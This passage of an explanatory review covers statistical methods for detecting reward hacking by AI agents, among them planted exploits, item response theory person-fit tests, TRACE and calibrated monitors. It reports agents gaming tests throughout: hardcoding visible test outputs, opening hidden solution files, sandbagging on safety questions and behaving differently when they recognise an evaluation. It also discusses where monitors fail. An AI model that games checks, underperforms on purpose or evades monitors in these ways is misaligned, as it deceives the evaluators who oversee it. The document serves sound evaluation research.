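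In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because its visible score was lower.

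Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming of the tests, but even the real compiler had a gap of 10 points. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. The hidden tests are harder, so an honest but imperfect programmer would also lose points on them. To use the gap as evidence of cheating, an evaluator would need a model of how many points such a programmer would lose, much as Regan's test needs an expected number of matches.

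That honest model would have to account for program size. The 90th percentile of the gap rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, and honest programmers also find large systems harder to fit together.

Planting a particular shortcut makes the gap easier to interpret. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented data and asked them to predict a number for each sample. In one task, each sample comes from a source, such as a device, that adds its own fixed amount to the number. The public test set contains the same sources as the training data, so an agent can look the amount up. The hidden set contains only new sources, so the lookup no longer helps.

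Across three such tasks, two language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median increase in error on the hidden set was 1.005 for runs classified as reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

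A large gap here shows that the agent used the shortcut, but using it isn't always cheating. Statisticians routinely use a device's past values to predict its new ones. The evidence of cheating is clearer in runs where the instructions warned against this kind of leakage. The rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning.

### Bait that records its own use

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant exploits in text games and have the environment report when an agent uses one. The agent can act only through software that checks each action against a list of the planted exploits, so no judge has to interpret the transcript.

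The 21 games contain four kinds of bait: a file with the answer, a bug in the game's code, a file that reveals the opponent's instructions, and a file that lets the agent alter what the opponent reads. Twelve models took the bait in an average of 17.2% of their three-game runs, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni apply the method in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* to 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. Each task has an extra folder named "admin" that contains the reference solution and the tests, and a program logs every access to them. These are the shares of runs in which newer models opened the files:

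| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to access solution or test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because in practice developers don't know the exact weakness and so can't warn against it. The method detects only the planted exploits, so an unflagged run may still involve cheating.

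A flag proves that the agent accessed the file, but not that it meant to cheat. A note in the folder describes the files as reference solutions and tests but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. An agent that searches every file for a word could trigger the log by accident. Roth, Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and a weak model may trigger a planted bug by mistake.

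Evaluators can reduce this ambiguity by explicitly forbidding access, as in the two right-hand columns. They can also check whether material from the file appears in the submission, or plant a similar file with no useful content and count how often agents open it. Repeating the task is also informative. When Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games in a row, a model that had taken the bait once almost always took it again.

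### Available exploits and used exploits

Most tasks contain exploits that nobody planted, and an honest agent may never use them. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents must work out which customer records belong together. One agent did this from the records, while another found the hidden answers in a public online repository and copied them, and both got full marks.

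Before a run, BenchShield maps the routes by which an agent could reach the answers, the grader or the score. During the run, it records events such as the agent seeing a protected file, changing it or submitting its work. It also records where the final score came from. It then links these events in order to show whether the agent attempted or used one of the routes. Language-model auditors review ambiguous events, but they can't alter the record.

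Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs of known type:

| Type of run | No problem | Exploit available but not used | Exploit attempted or used | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no exploit available | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, exploit available | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield was right in 121 of the 126 runs where it reached a verdict, or 96%. That average understates the risk of false alarms for honest agents, because it includes 34 runs of the tasks' own reference solutions, which were the easiest cases, and exploits replayed from earlier attempts. The middle row, in which live agents worked honestly on vulnerable tasks, is the most realistic test of false alarms. BenchShield wrongly flagged three of the 40 runs it judged there, a false-positive rate of 7.5% with a 95% interval from about 3% to 20%.

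A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. But Ghosh found that, on simpler contest problems, a language-model judge caught all 55 violations, while fixed rules applied to a protected record caught only 27. Code that fits a faulty test may not touch any forbidden file, so a record of file access and network use can look normal. The record is better evidence of where an answer came from, but a judge is better at recognising that the answer doesn't do the intended job.

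### Whether the results carry over to ordinary tasks

An agent that recognises a planted task may behave differently on it. Snorkel AI (2026) found signs that the agent recognised it was taking a benchmark in 49.0% of Fable 5's trials, compared with 16.7% of Opus 4.8's and 2.0% of GPT-5.5's. Among 570 transcripts from runs without a monitoring notice, Ghosh found only one in which the model remarked that it was being tested. But those transcripts left out the models' private reasoning, and Sonnet and Opus wrote little outside it, so they may have recognised far more tests than the transcripts show.

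Recognition could bias the results in either direction. Ghosh's notices suggest that an agent will cheat less if it thinks someone is watching. In Snorkel AI's trials, however, agents that were aware of the benchmark were more likely to look for existing solutions.

Ordinary tasks also differ in the exploits they offer. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on three benchmarks. Each model violated the specification on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but cheated on at most 2% of EvilGenie's. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but had the lowest violation rate on ImpossibleBench. Evaluators therefore can't treat a model's rate on one kind of exploit as its general tendency to cheat.

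The effect of difficulty also varies. Agents tended to cheat more on harder tasks in both the text games and the terminal tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks. An agent may be more inclined to look for the answer when a game is hard, but it may not be able to fake a repair to a complicated program it can't understand.

### What an alarm means after the exploits are gone

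Once evaluators know which exploits agents use, they can remove many of them. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the grader in a separate environment would block the known exploits in 82–95% of the tasks that let agents see protected material, control the grader, add undeclared files or tamper with the score. It would not help when the grader counts a crash as success or the tests accept a wrong solution. Blocking one exploit can also leave another available, as Luo and colleagues found when they repaired benchmarks.

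Successful repairs lower the base rate of cheating, so a later flag from the same monitor is weaker evidence. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of attempts that involve cheating and 2% of honest ones. If 200 of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, it flags 160 of those and 16 honest ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. If repairs reduce the number that involve cheating to 10 in 1,000, it flags 8 of those and about 20 honest ones, so only 29% of its flags are correct.

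The remaining cheats may also be harder to recognise, because they use methods the evaluators didn't anticipate. If the monitor catches only 20% of them, it flags 2 cheating attempts and 20 honest ones, so 9% of its flags are correct. Just as FIDE sets a higher threshold for over-the-board chess, evaluators who have repaired a benchmark should require stronger evidence before they treat a flag as cheating, such as a log entry showing that the agent tried to open a file it was told to leave alone.

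## Comparing an agent's results with its estimated ability

Planted exploits reveal only the cheating that evaluators planned for, whereas a chess test can flag any result that is too good for the player's rating. To do the same for AI agents, evaluators need a measure of ability, like a chess rating, from which they can estimate how likely an agent is to pass each task honestly.

### Rating agents and tasks together

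Exam designers estimate such probabilities with item response theory, a statistical model that infers test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. A test-taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1 and a 95% chance if a is 3.

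With a = 1, this is the Elo formula in different units, and a task is like an opponent with a fixed rating. One unit of ability equals about 174 rating points. Evaluators can fit the model to a table of which AI models passed which tasks, then calculate a z-score for an agent's passes, as Regan does for moves that match the engine's.

The probabilities can also help evaluators choose which trajectories to read. Suppose an agent tries to cheat on 5% of tasks, regardless of difficulty, and 90% of those attempts pass. On tasks that it passes 90% of the time when it doesn't cheat, about 5% of its passes involve cheating. On tasks that it passes only 2% of the time when it doesn't cheat, about 70% of its passes do.

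### Five tasks and an improbable pattern

A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for a test-taker of the estimated ability. One of the most popular is l_z, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, defines as a standardised log-likelihood. Let X be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

l = Σ [X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)],

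and l_z is the distance of l from its expected value, in standard deviations. A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern is much less probable than the patterns such a test-taker usually produces.

For example, an agent might attempt five tasks with a = 1 and difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If its ability, estimated from earlier results, is 0, its chances of passing are 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12%. The expected log-likelihood is −2.59, with a standard deviation of 1.11. If the agent fails the two easiest tasks and passes the other three, the probability of that pattern is 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.12, or about 0.0005. The logarithm of this probability is −7.57, so l_z is (−7.57 + 2.59)/1.11 = −4.49.

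| Results, from easiest to hardest task | Passes | l_z | Z-score for the number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, pass, fail, fail | 3 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| fail, fail, pass, pass, pass | 3 | −4.49 | 0.5 |
| pass, pass, fail, fail, pass | 3 | −0.89 | 0.5 |
| pass, pass, pass, pass, pass | 5 | −1.79 | 2.7 |

An agent that passes the three easiest tasks and one that passes the three hardest have the same number of passes but different values of l_z. An agent that solves the two easiest tasks and cheats on the hardest gets an l_z of only −0.89, so l_z is much less sensitive to this kind of cheating.

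An agent that cheats whenever it is stuck would pass all five tasks. That result is suspicious if the evaluator estimated the agent's ability beforehand, but if the estimate comes from these same five results, the agent appears very able and the pattern looks normal. This is a serious weakness because agents in several experiments cheated more on harder tasks.

Five tasks are also too few for l_z to follow a normal distribution, which would put the chance of an l_z of −4.49 or lower at one in 280,000. The actual chance is about one in 970.

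On longer tests, estimating the ability from the same answers causes a different error. The estimate adjusts to fit the answers, so honest test-takers' l_z varies less than the bell curve predicts, and a threshold taken from the curve flags too few people. A corrected version, l_z*, uses a smaller variance:

Σ w²P(1 − P) − (Σ wP′)²/I, where w = ln(P/(1 − P)).

Here P′ is the rate at which P rises with ability, and I measures how precisely the answers determine the ability. The subtracted term is the variation that the estimate has absorbed.

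### A trial on safety questions

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. It then tested whether l_z could detect sandbagging, which normally means deliberately underperforming on a test. In this experiment, however, the sandbagging models refused more requests than usual, which raised their scores.

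A hidden instruction told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for all 196 harmful requests in the test. Others were told to follow it only in the category of harm where they were weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The threshold was the 10th percentile of l_z among 171 models without the instruction, which set the false-positive rate at 10%.

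| When the model was extra cautious | Runs | Flagged by l_z | Median rise in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 31 | 90% | 0.24–0.35 |
| After a trigger phrase | 30 | 97% | 0.24–0.35 |
| On every request | 31 | 35% | 1.69 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried three wordings of the instruction, and l_z detected at least 80% of selective sandbagging with each. The samples are small, so the true detection rate for the weakest-category runs could be from about 75% to 97%.

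A rise of 1.69 in ability increases the chance of a refusal from 50% to 84% on a question with a = 1. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-question test with its earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every request. The other check missed most of these runs because the answers resembled those of an ordinary, stricter model. The two checks together caught 94–97% of each kind of sandbagging, but using both may raise the false-positive rate above 10%.

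A 10% false-positive rate would be far too high for punishing anyone, though it may be acceptable for deciding which models to examine again. A stricter threshold would be hard to set from this comparison group, because 171 honest models are too few to estimate an error rate of one in 10,000. The chosen threshold was −0.87, which would give a false-positive rate of 19% if the scores followed the bell curve, rather than the measured 10%. The difference is consistent with the narrower spread that Sinharay describes, and it is a reason to measure the threshold on real models instead of taking it from the curve.

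No one seems to have tested person-fit statistics directly against reward hacking yet. The sandbagging results make such a test worthwhile, but applying them to agents that tamper with graders is an extrapolation. A model told to be cautious in one category produces uneven results, whereas an agent that cheats when stuck may turn the very failures that would have revealed its ability into passes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used models that were following a prompt, not models that had learned to evade detection.

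### Leaked questions

Research on benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into training data, is closer to the problem of unearned passes. A leaked question is easier than it should be for the models that memorised it.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares each model's accuracy on original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that memorised the originals should do better on those. The comparison needs a baseline from a clean model. On one benchmark, even clean models scored 21 percentage points higher on the originals because paraphrasing made the questions harder for every model. Without a baseline, this difference would have suggested widespread cheating, as with the gap between visible and hidden tests.

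They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Under ordinary leakage, the excess gap averaged 18.7 percentage points, and the method flagged six of the eight models. With only one pass through the leaked questions, it flagged five of eight. It flagged neither of the two models trained only on legitimate material, but two is far too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

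The method missed all eight models trained on the paraphrases. A 33.4-point gap between scores on the paraphrases and scores on newly written questions did reveal that leak. The reference questions must therefore be ones the model was not trained on, and evaluators may not know which questions those are.

Ranking 47 public models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, by paraphrased questions instead of the originals barely changed their order, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings. Contamination that helps every model equally raises all the scores, so no model stands out. Similarly, if every agent used the same exploit, none would stand out and the task would look easy.

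If only some models cheat, it may be possible to identify both which models cheated and which questions were compromised. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data* (2019) does this for human test-takers, using their answers alone. Its estimates of who had cheated mostly agreed with the testing programme's labels. For agents, tasks with a working exploit would take the place of leaked questions.

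Detection becomes much harder when few questions are affected. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) treats the results as a mixture of clean and exposed questions. Suppose a model passes 50% of clean questions and 90% of exposed ones. If every question were exposed, about 14 questions would give an average z-score of 3. If only a tenth were exposed, the model's pass rate would exceed the clean rate by 4 points instead of 40, and the evaluator would need about 1,400 questions to reach the same average z-score. Running the same 14 questions 100 times would not provide the same evidence. Repeated attempts at a question depend on each other, so the paper counts them as a single observation.

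### Effort as a second signal

Some chess detectors use time per move as well as move quality, and researchers examine response times on human exams. A possible equivalent for a language model is how much reasoning it needs before it can answer successfully.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method that cuts a model's written reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately. At each cut, TRACE estimates the average reward, using five sampled answers for maths problems. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. The length of the reasoning is a poor measure of effort, because a model that already has the answer can still write out a long, plausible derivation.

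These made-up results illustrate the calculation:

| Share of reasoning kept | Reward when solving the problem | Reward when using a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| TRACE score | 0.275 | 0.975 |

Both attempts earn the full reward, and a reader might find both derivations convincing, but the high score of one attempt shows that it hardly needed its derivation.

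To test this, Wang and colleagues trained small language models on problems with deliberate loopholes. In one maths setting, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. Some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so their reasoning contained almost nothing suspicious. TRACE could still detect the exploit, because the models also gave negative answers when their reasoning was cut off early.

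The researchers identified the real cases of cheating without relying on the written reasoning. They replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one to see whether the model then failed, or checked the original answer with a sound verifier. They compared TRACE with a much larger language model that read the full reasoning. The measure was F1, which combines the positive predictive value and the power and is 1 for a perfect detector:

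| Setting, with a 3-billion-parameter model | TRACE | Language-model monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers leaked throughout training | near 1.0 | near 0.7 |
| Code, solutions leaked throughout training | about 0.6 | below 0.1 |
| Maths, loopholes in only part of the training data | above 0.8 | lower |

TRACE clearly did better than the monitor, but F1 doesn't give the false-positive rate, and it depends on how common cheating is in the sample. If half the attempts involve cheating, a detector that flags every attempt gets an F1 of 0.67. The 0.6 for code is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many of the attempts were honest.

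The method can also help find exploits that nobody anticipated. Wang and colleagues divided attempts into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the problems in the two groups differed. The model correctly identified the leaked ID numbers. It didn't find the leak when they grouped the attempts by the monitor's verdicts instead.

Low effort is suspicious only if the task should have been hard. Easy tasks can make an honest model look like a cheat, much as quick, obvious moves made Regan's senior players look superhuman. Multiple-choice questions can do the same if the model can guess the answers. TRACE can also flag a model that has learned to keep writing after it has found the answer.

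The threshold doesn't fully correct for this. Wang and colleagues use the model's average TRACE score before training, assuming that the model did not yet cheat. An average has no fixed false-positive rate, and honest attempts may score above it. If the original model already used some leaked answers, the threshold will be too high and will miss later cheating. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from problems known to have no loophole, which would also let evaluators choose a percentile of those scores.

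Newer models create a bigger difficulty because they can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem models could solve with no written steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. On such problems, GPT-6 Astra could earn the reward honestly before the first cut and still get a TRACE score near 1. The method may still work on longer tasks, but its results with small 2025 models are weak evidence of how well.

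Evaluators could run the verifier on a tool-using agent's work after every step and record when the work first passes. An early pass would be stronger evidence of cheating if other agents of similar ability had needed many more steps for the same task. An early pass alone would not establish cheating, since a one-line repair can be both quick and correct.

### Why an agent's ability is hard to estimate

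AI models improve too quickly between versions to have a stable rating. If an evaluator judges a new model by the previous version's estimated ability, and the new model is one unit better on a logistic scale, it should pass about 73 of 100 tasks that the old version had a 50% chance of passing. The evaluator would expect 50 passes, with a standard deviation of 5, so the improvement would produce a z-score of 4.6 without any cheating. Outdated ratings cause the same problem for teenage chess players, but to a much smaller degree.

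A model can change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one online service's scored answers differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of truthfulness questions. Ordinary variation would have produced a difference of about 2%. Evaluators would need to measure each version again, ideally on tasks where they have blocked the known exploits.

Using older models as a clean comparison group doesn't solve the problem. In one set of 12 models that Xiao and Cheng examined, 9 of 11 benchmarks came out before any of the models. A larger set included some older models, but they were so much weaker than the newer ones that the comparison gave contradictory results.

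A single number may also describe an agent badly. Even among the safety benchmarks, one underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness. A coding agent may be excellent in one programming language and poor in another, so it could fail "easy" tasks and pass "hard" ones without cheating. An agent that understands a software project may also pass several of its tasks together, so treating those passes as independent exaggerates the evidence, as it does with related chess moves.

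Estimating a separate ability for each skill would help, but it requires more data. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while this unusually large study had 192 AI models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their statistical model to half of the AI models, the 25 most discriminating questions on one benchmark retained only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Constraining the estimates raised this to 68%, which still leaves considerable uncertainty about what an honest agent should pass.

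Cheating on the reference tasks raises the estimated ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Most of Fable 5's passes on SWE-Bench Pro involved violations, so an ability estimate based on those passes would mostly measure its success at cheating, and further cheating would look normal. Cheating can also inflate a chess rating, but a federation can get better reference data by supervising in-person games.

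The closest equivalent for agents is a carefully sealed and audited evaluation, but an agent that suspects a test may not behave as it ordinarily does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An evaluator who discarded those runs would have only 4% of the runs left, and those might not be typical.

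The problem extends beyond one company. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models at first almost never recognized tests, but within a few months did so nearly as often as American models.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and some evidence suggests that it can. Anthropic's researchers found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about how those choices changed the model's behaviour.

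If an agent cheats less when it recognises a test, the test gives a fairly accurate estimate of its ability, and later cheating may show up as more passes than the estimate predicts. If the agent deliberately underperforms on the test, the estimate will be too low, and its later honest work will look like cheating.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect on one task with a planted exploit. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% after the prompt added that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative. Fable 5.2 also tailored its solution to the evaluation data on an ordinary benchmark task with accidental flaws, so a low cheating rate on planted exploits doesn't guarantee that its other passes are safe to use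 as reference data.

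## False alarms when monitoring agents

A monitor that reads trajectories doesn't need an estimate of the agent's ability, so it isn't affected by outdated ratings. But it still needs a threshold for flagging, and its false alarms can outnumber the cases of cheating it catches.

### Six language models as monitors

Quan and colleagues tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 cases from six public datasets, at a cost of less than $5 per model. Each case contained a task and one response, which could include many tool calls. The monitor estimated the probability that the response was reward hacking, and an estimate of 50% or more counted as a flag. About half of the cases were hacks, so the published accuracies imply the detection rates in the last column:

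| Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate | Share of hacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets) | 0.960 | 9.4% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 85% |

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases, not how many honest ones it flags at a particular threshold. Gemini and Grok have the same AUROC, but Grok flagged four times the share of honest cases that Gemini did. GPT-5 Nano tended to give honest cases high scores, so a higher threshold would reduce its false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more hacks.

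The monitors did worse on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of multi-step tool use, which most resemble real agents' work. Among the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the others. The published differences imply that Gemini's detection rate fell from about 94% to 66% while its false-positive rate stayed near 1–2%, and that Qwen's detection rate fell from about 94% to 70% while its false-positive rate rose from 2% to nearly 10%. On tool use, Qwen would therefore raise about eight times as many false alarms as Gemini, although the two models look almost identical in the table.

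These datasets differ from the others in several ways, including length and type of cheating, so tool use may not be the only cause. The test also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (word fragments). All 153 came from MALT, more than a quarter of that dataset. Researchers had prompted models to produce most of the hacks in the test, and unprompted cheating may look different.

An evaluator who changes the monitor or its input has to measure the error rates again. Removing the agent's written reasoning from the transcript raised the AUROC of a small Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set of cases. Quan and colleagues also trained the small model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but it fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on one dataset.

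### How many flags are correct

The base rate of reward hacking can vary greatly between sets of tasks, even for a single model. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that METR's 2025 results for o3 showed reward hacking in 0.7% of attempts at HCAST, a general set of tasks, and in over 30% of attempts at RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks.

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of hacks and has Gemini's overall false-positive rate of 2.2%. At the lower base rate, 1,000 attempts include 7 hacks. The monitor flags about 6 of them and 22 honest attempts, so its positive predictive value is

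(0.9 × 0.007) / (0.9 × 0.007 + 0.022 × 0.993) = 22%.

At a base rate of 30%, it flags 270 hacks and 15 honest attempts, and 95% of its flags are correct. The table adds two other measured rates and a monitor with GPT-5 Nano's false-positive rate:

| Setting | Base rate | Correct flags at 2.2% false positives | Correct flags at 35.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on HCAST | 0.7% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-5 on HCAST and RE-Bench | 2.3% | 49% | 6% |
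| Seven agents on a classification task with a planted shortcut | 16.3% | 89% | 33% |
| o3 on RE-Bench | 30% | 95% | 52% |

The GPT-5 rate comes from a METR study that found 18 hacks in 789 attempts. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's monitoring missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest attempts. At those rates, the monitoring would produce 15 correct flags and about 35 wrong ones on those 789 attempts, a positive predictive value of 30%. If METR measured the miss rate on only those 18 hacks, the true miss rate could be from about 6% to 39%. On the simpler programming problems in EvilGenie, GPT-5 as a monitor missed the same share of hacks but flagged only 1% of honest attempts.

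The third rate comes from Prasad and colleagues, who classified 20.8% of Kimi K2.5's 178 judged runs as reward hacking. The base rate depends on which runs are counted. The agent recorded no experiments in 99 of the 178 runs, and among the other 79 the rate was 46.8%. An evaluator who monitors only completed work should use the higher figure.

Base rates also change when a developer releases a new model. Luo and colleagues found that violation rates generally rose from one release to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. If a new model never cheats on a set of tasks, every flag it receives on them is a false alarm, however accurate the monitor is. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against combining reward-hacking rates from different settings. It recommends that each report state what counts as one case, whether the agent could inspect the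 tests, how many independent runs were done, and how the evaluators decided what was a hack.

### From a running score to an alarm

An evaluator who wants to stop an agent before it finishes has to check it repeatedly, and every check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each honest step had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, 63% of honest 1,000-step runs would trigger at least one.

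Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, limit the false-positive rate for the whole trajectory. They designed the method to predict whether an attempt will fail, not whether the agent is cheating. It starts with the scores that another model gives the attempt after each step, then proceeds as follows:

1. From past trajectories, learn to estimate g, the probability that an attempt will succeed given all its scores so far.
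2. Convert g into a ratio M = ((1 − g)/g) × (π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of past attempts that succeeded.
3. Take a separate set of successful trajectories and record the highest M that each one reached.
4. Set the alarm threshold high enough that few successful trajectories should ever exceed it.

For example, suppose 60% of past attempts succeeded and the current one has an estimated 20% chance of success. Then M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, so scores like these are six times as likely in a failing attempt as in a successful one. If the estimates were exact, M would be an e-process, and an alarm threshold of 100 would limit false alarms to 1%. The estimates aren't exact, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from real trajectories.

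Accurate probabilities of success do not by themselves limit false alarms. Suppose a model correctly gives 9,900 attempts a 0.5% chance of success and another 100 a 50% chance. About 50 attempts in each group will succeed. An evaluator who stops every attempt with less than a 1% chance of success will therefore stop about half of the successful attempts rather than 1% of them.

### How many honest trajectories are needed

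A low limit on false alarms requires a lot of data. If a share α of honest trajectories exceeds some level of M, the chance that n independent ones all stay below it is (1 − α)^n. To have 95% confidence in the limit, the evaluator needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α), or roughly 3/α.

Sadhuka and colleagues use half of their data to learn the ratio and half to set the threshold, which doubles the total:

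| Limit on false alarms | Honest trajectories to set the threshold | Total with an equal number for learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 31,574 (a chess z-score of 4) | about 95,000 | about 190,000 |
| 1 in 3.5 million (a chess z-score of 5) | about 10.5 million | about 21 million |

The evaluator also needs examples of the behaviour the monitor should detect. Regan can use much less data because his test adds up many moves, and the bell curve then predicts how often extreme totals occur. A monitor's scores don't follow a known curve, so the evaluator has to observe enough honest trajectories to see how high their scores go.

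At 95% confidence, one set of calibration data in 20 may still give a threshold that is too low. Sadhuka and colleagues count this risk toward the overall false-alarm limit in their experiments. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this raises the number of trajectories needed to set the threshold from 2,995 to about 10,200.

### Hacked successes in the honest group

E-valuator's null hypothesis is that the trajectory is successful. A trajectory in which the agent passes by replacing the tests also counts as successful if the evaluator relies on the verifier's result. To detect reward hacking, the evaluator must first remove these trajectories from the honest group.

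Suppose 5% of the passing trajectories used to set the threshold are hacks, and the evaluator wants to limit false alarms to 1%. The method will choose a threshold that no more than about 1% of all these trajectories exceed, so even if every hack scores higher than every honest attempt, the monitor can flag only about a fifth of the hacks. The problem is worse with the minimum amount of data, because the threshold is then the highest score in the set. A single hack left in the data could raise it so far that the monitor misses nearly all similar hacks.

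Removing the hacks requires an audit, which may miss some. An evaluator could instead collect honest trajectories in an environment with the known exploits blocked, but the agent may behave differently there. The limit on false alarms holds only if the honest trajectories used for calibration resemble those the monitor will later check. If the monitor will check every attempt, the calibration set should include honest failures, because a stuck agent may look suspicious even when it isn't cheating.

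### A simpler alarm

Sadhuka and colleagues tested their method, E-valuator, on mathematics and question-answering tasks, mostly with high limits on the false alarm rate. On one question-answering dataset with a limit of 40%, it flagged 78% of unsuccessful trajectories and 31% of successful ones. With the same nominal limit, the raw scores flagged 84% of unsuccessful trajectories and 60% of successful ones. A single threshold on the raw scores, chosen by E-valuator's calibration procedure, kept the false alarm rate to 12% but caught only 36% of failures.

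The scores were poor, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. If the scores for failures and successes followed bell curves of equal width, the evaluator would catch only about 1% of failures with a false-alarm limit of 1 in 1,000, even at an AUROC of 0.70. Calibration can make that limit reliable, but it can't make the scores better at distinguishing failures from successes.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a single threshold can work about as well as E-valuator. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed level, which they choose using labelled examples. They compared the methods on mathematics problems and two datasets of harmful conversations. On the mathematics problems, E-valuator detected somewhat more wrong answers, but the simple monitor raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution.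 Each of these two methods caught more harmful output than the other on one of the conversation datasets.

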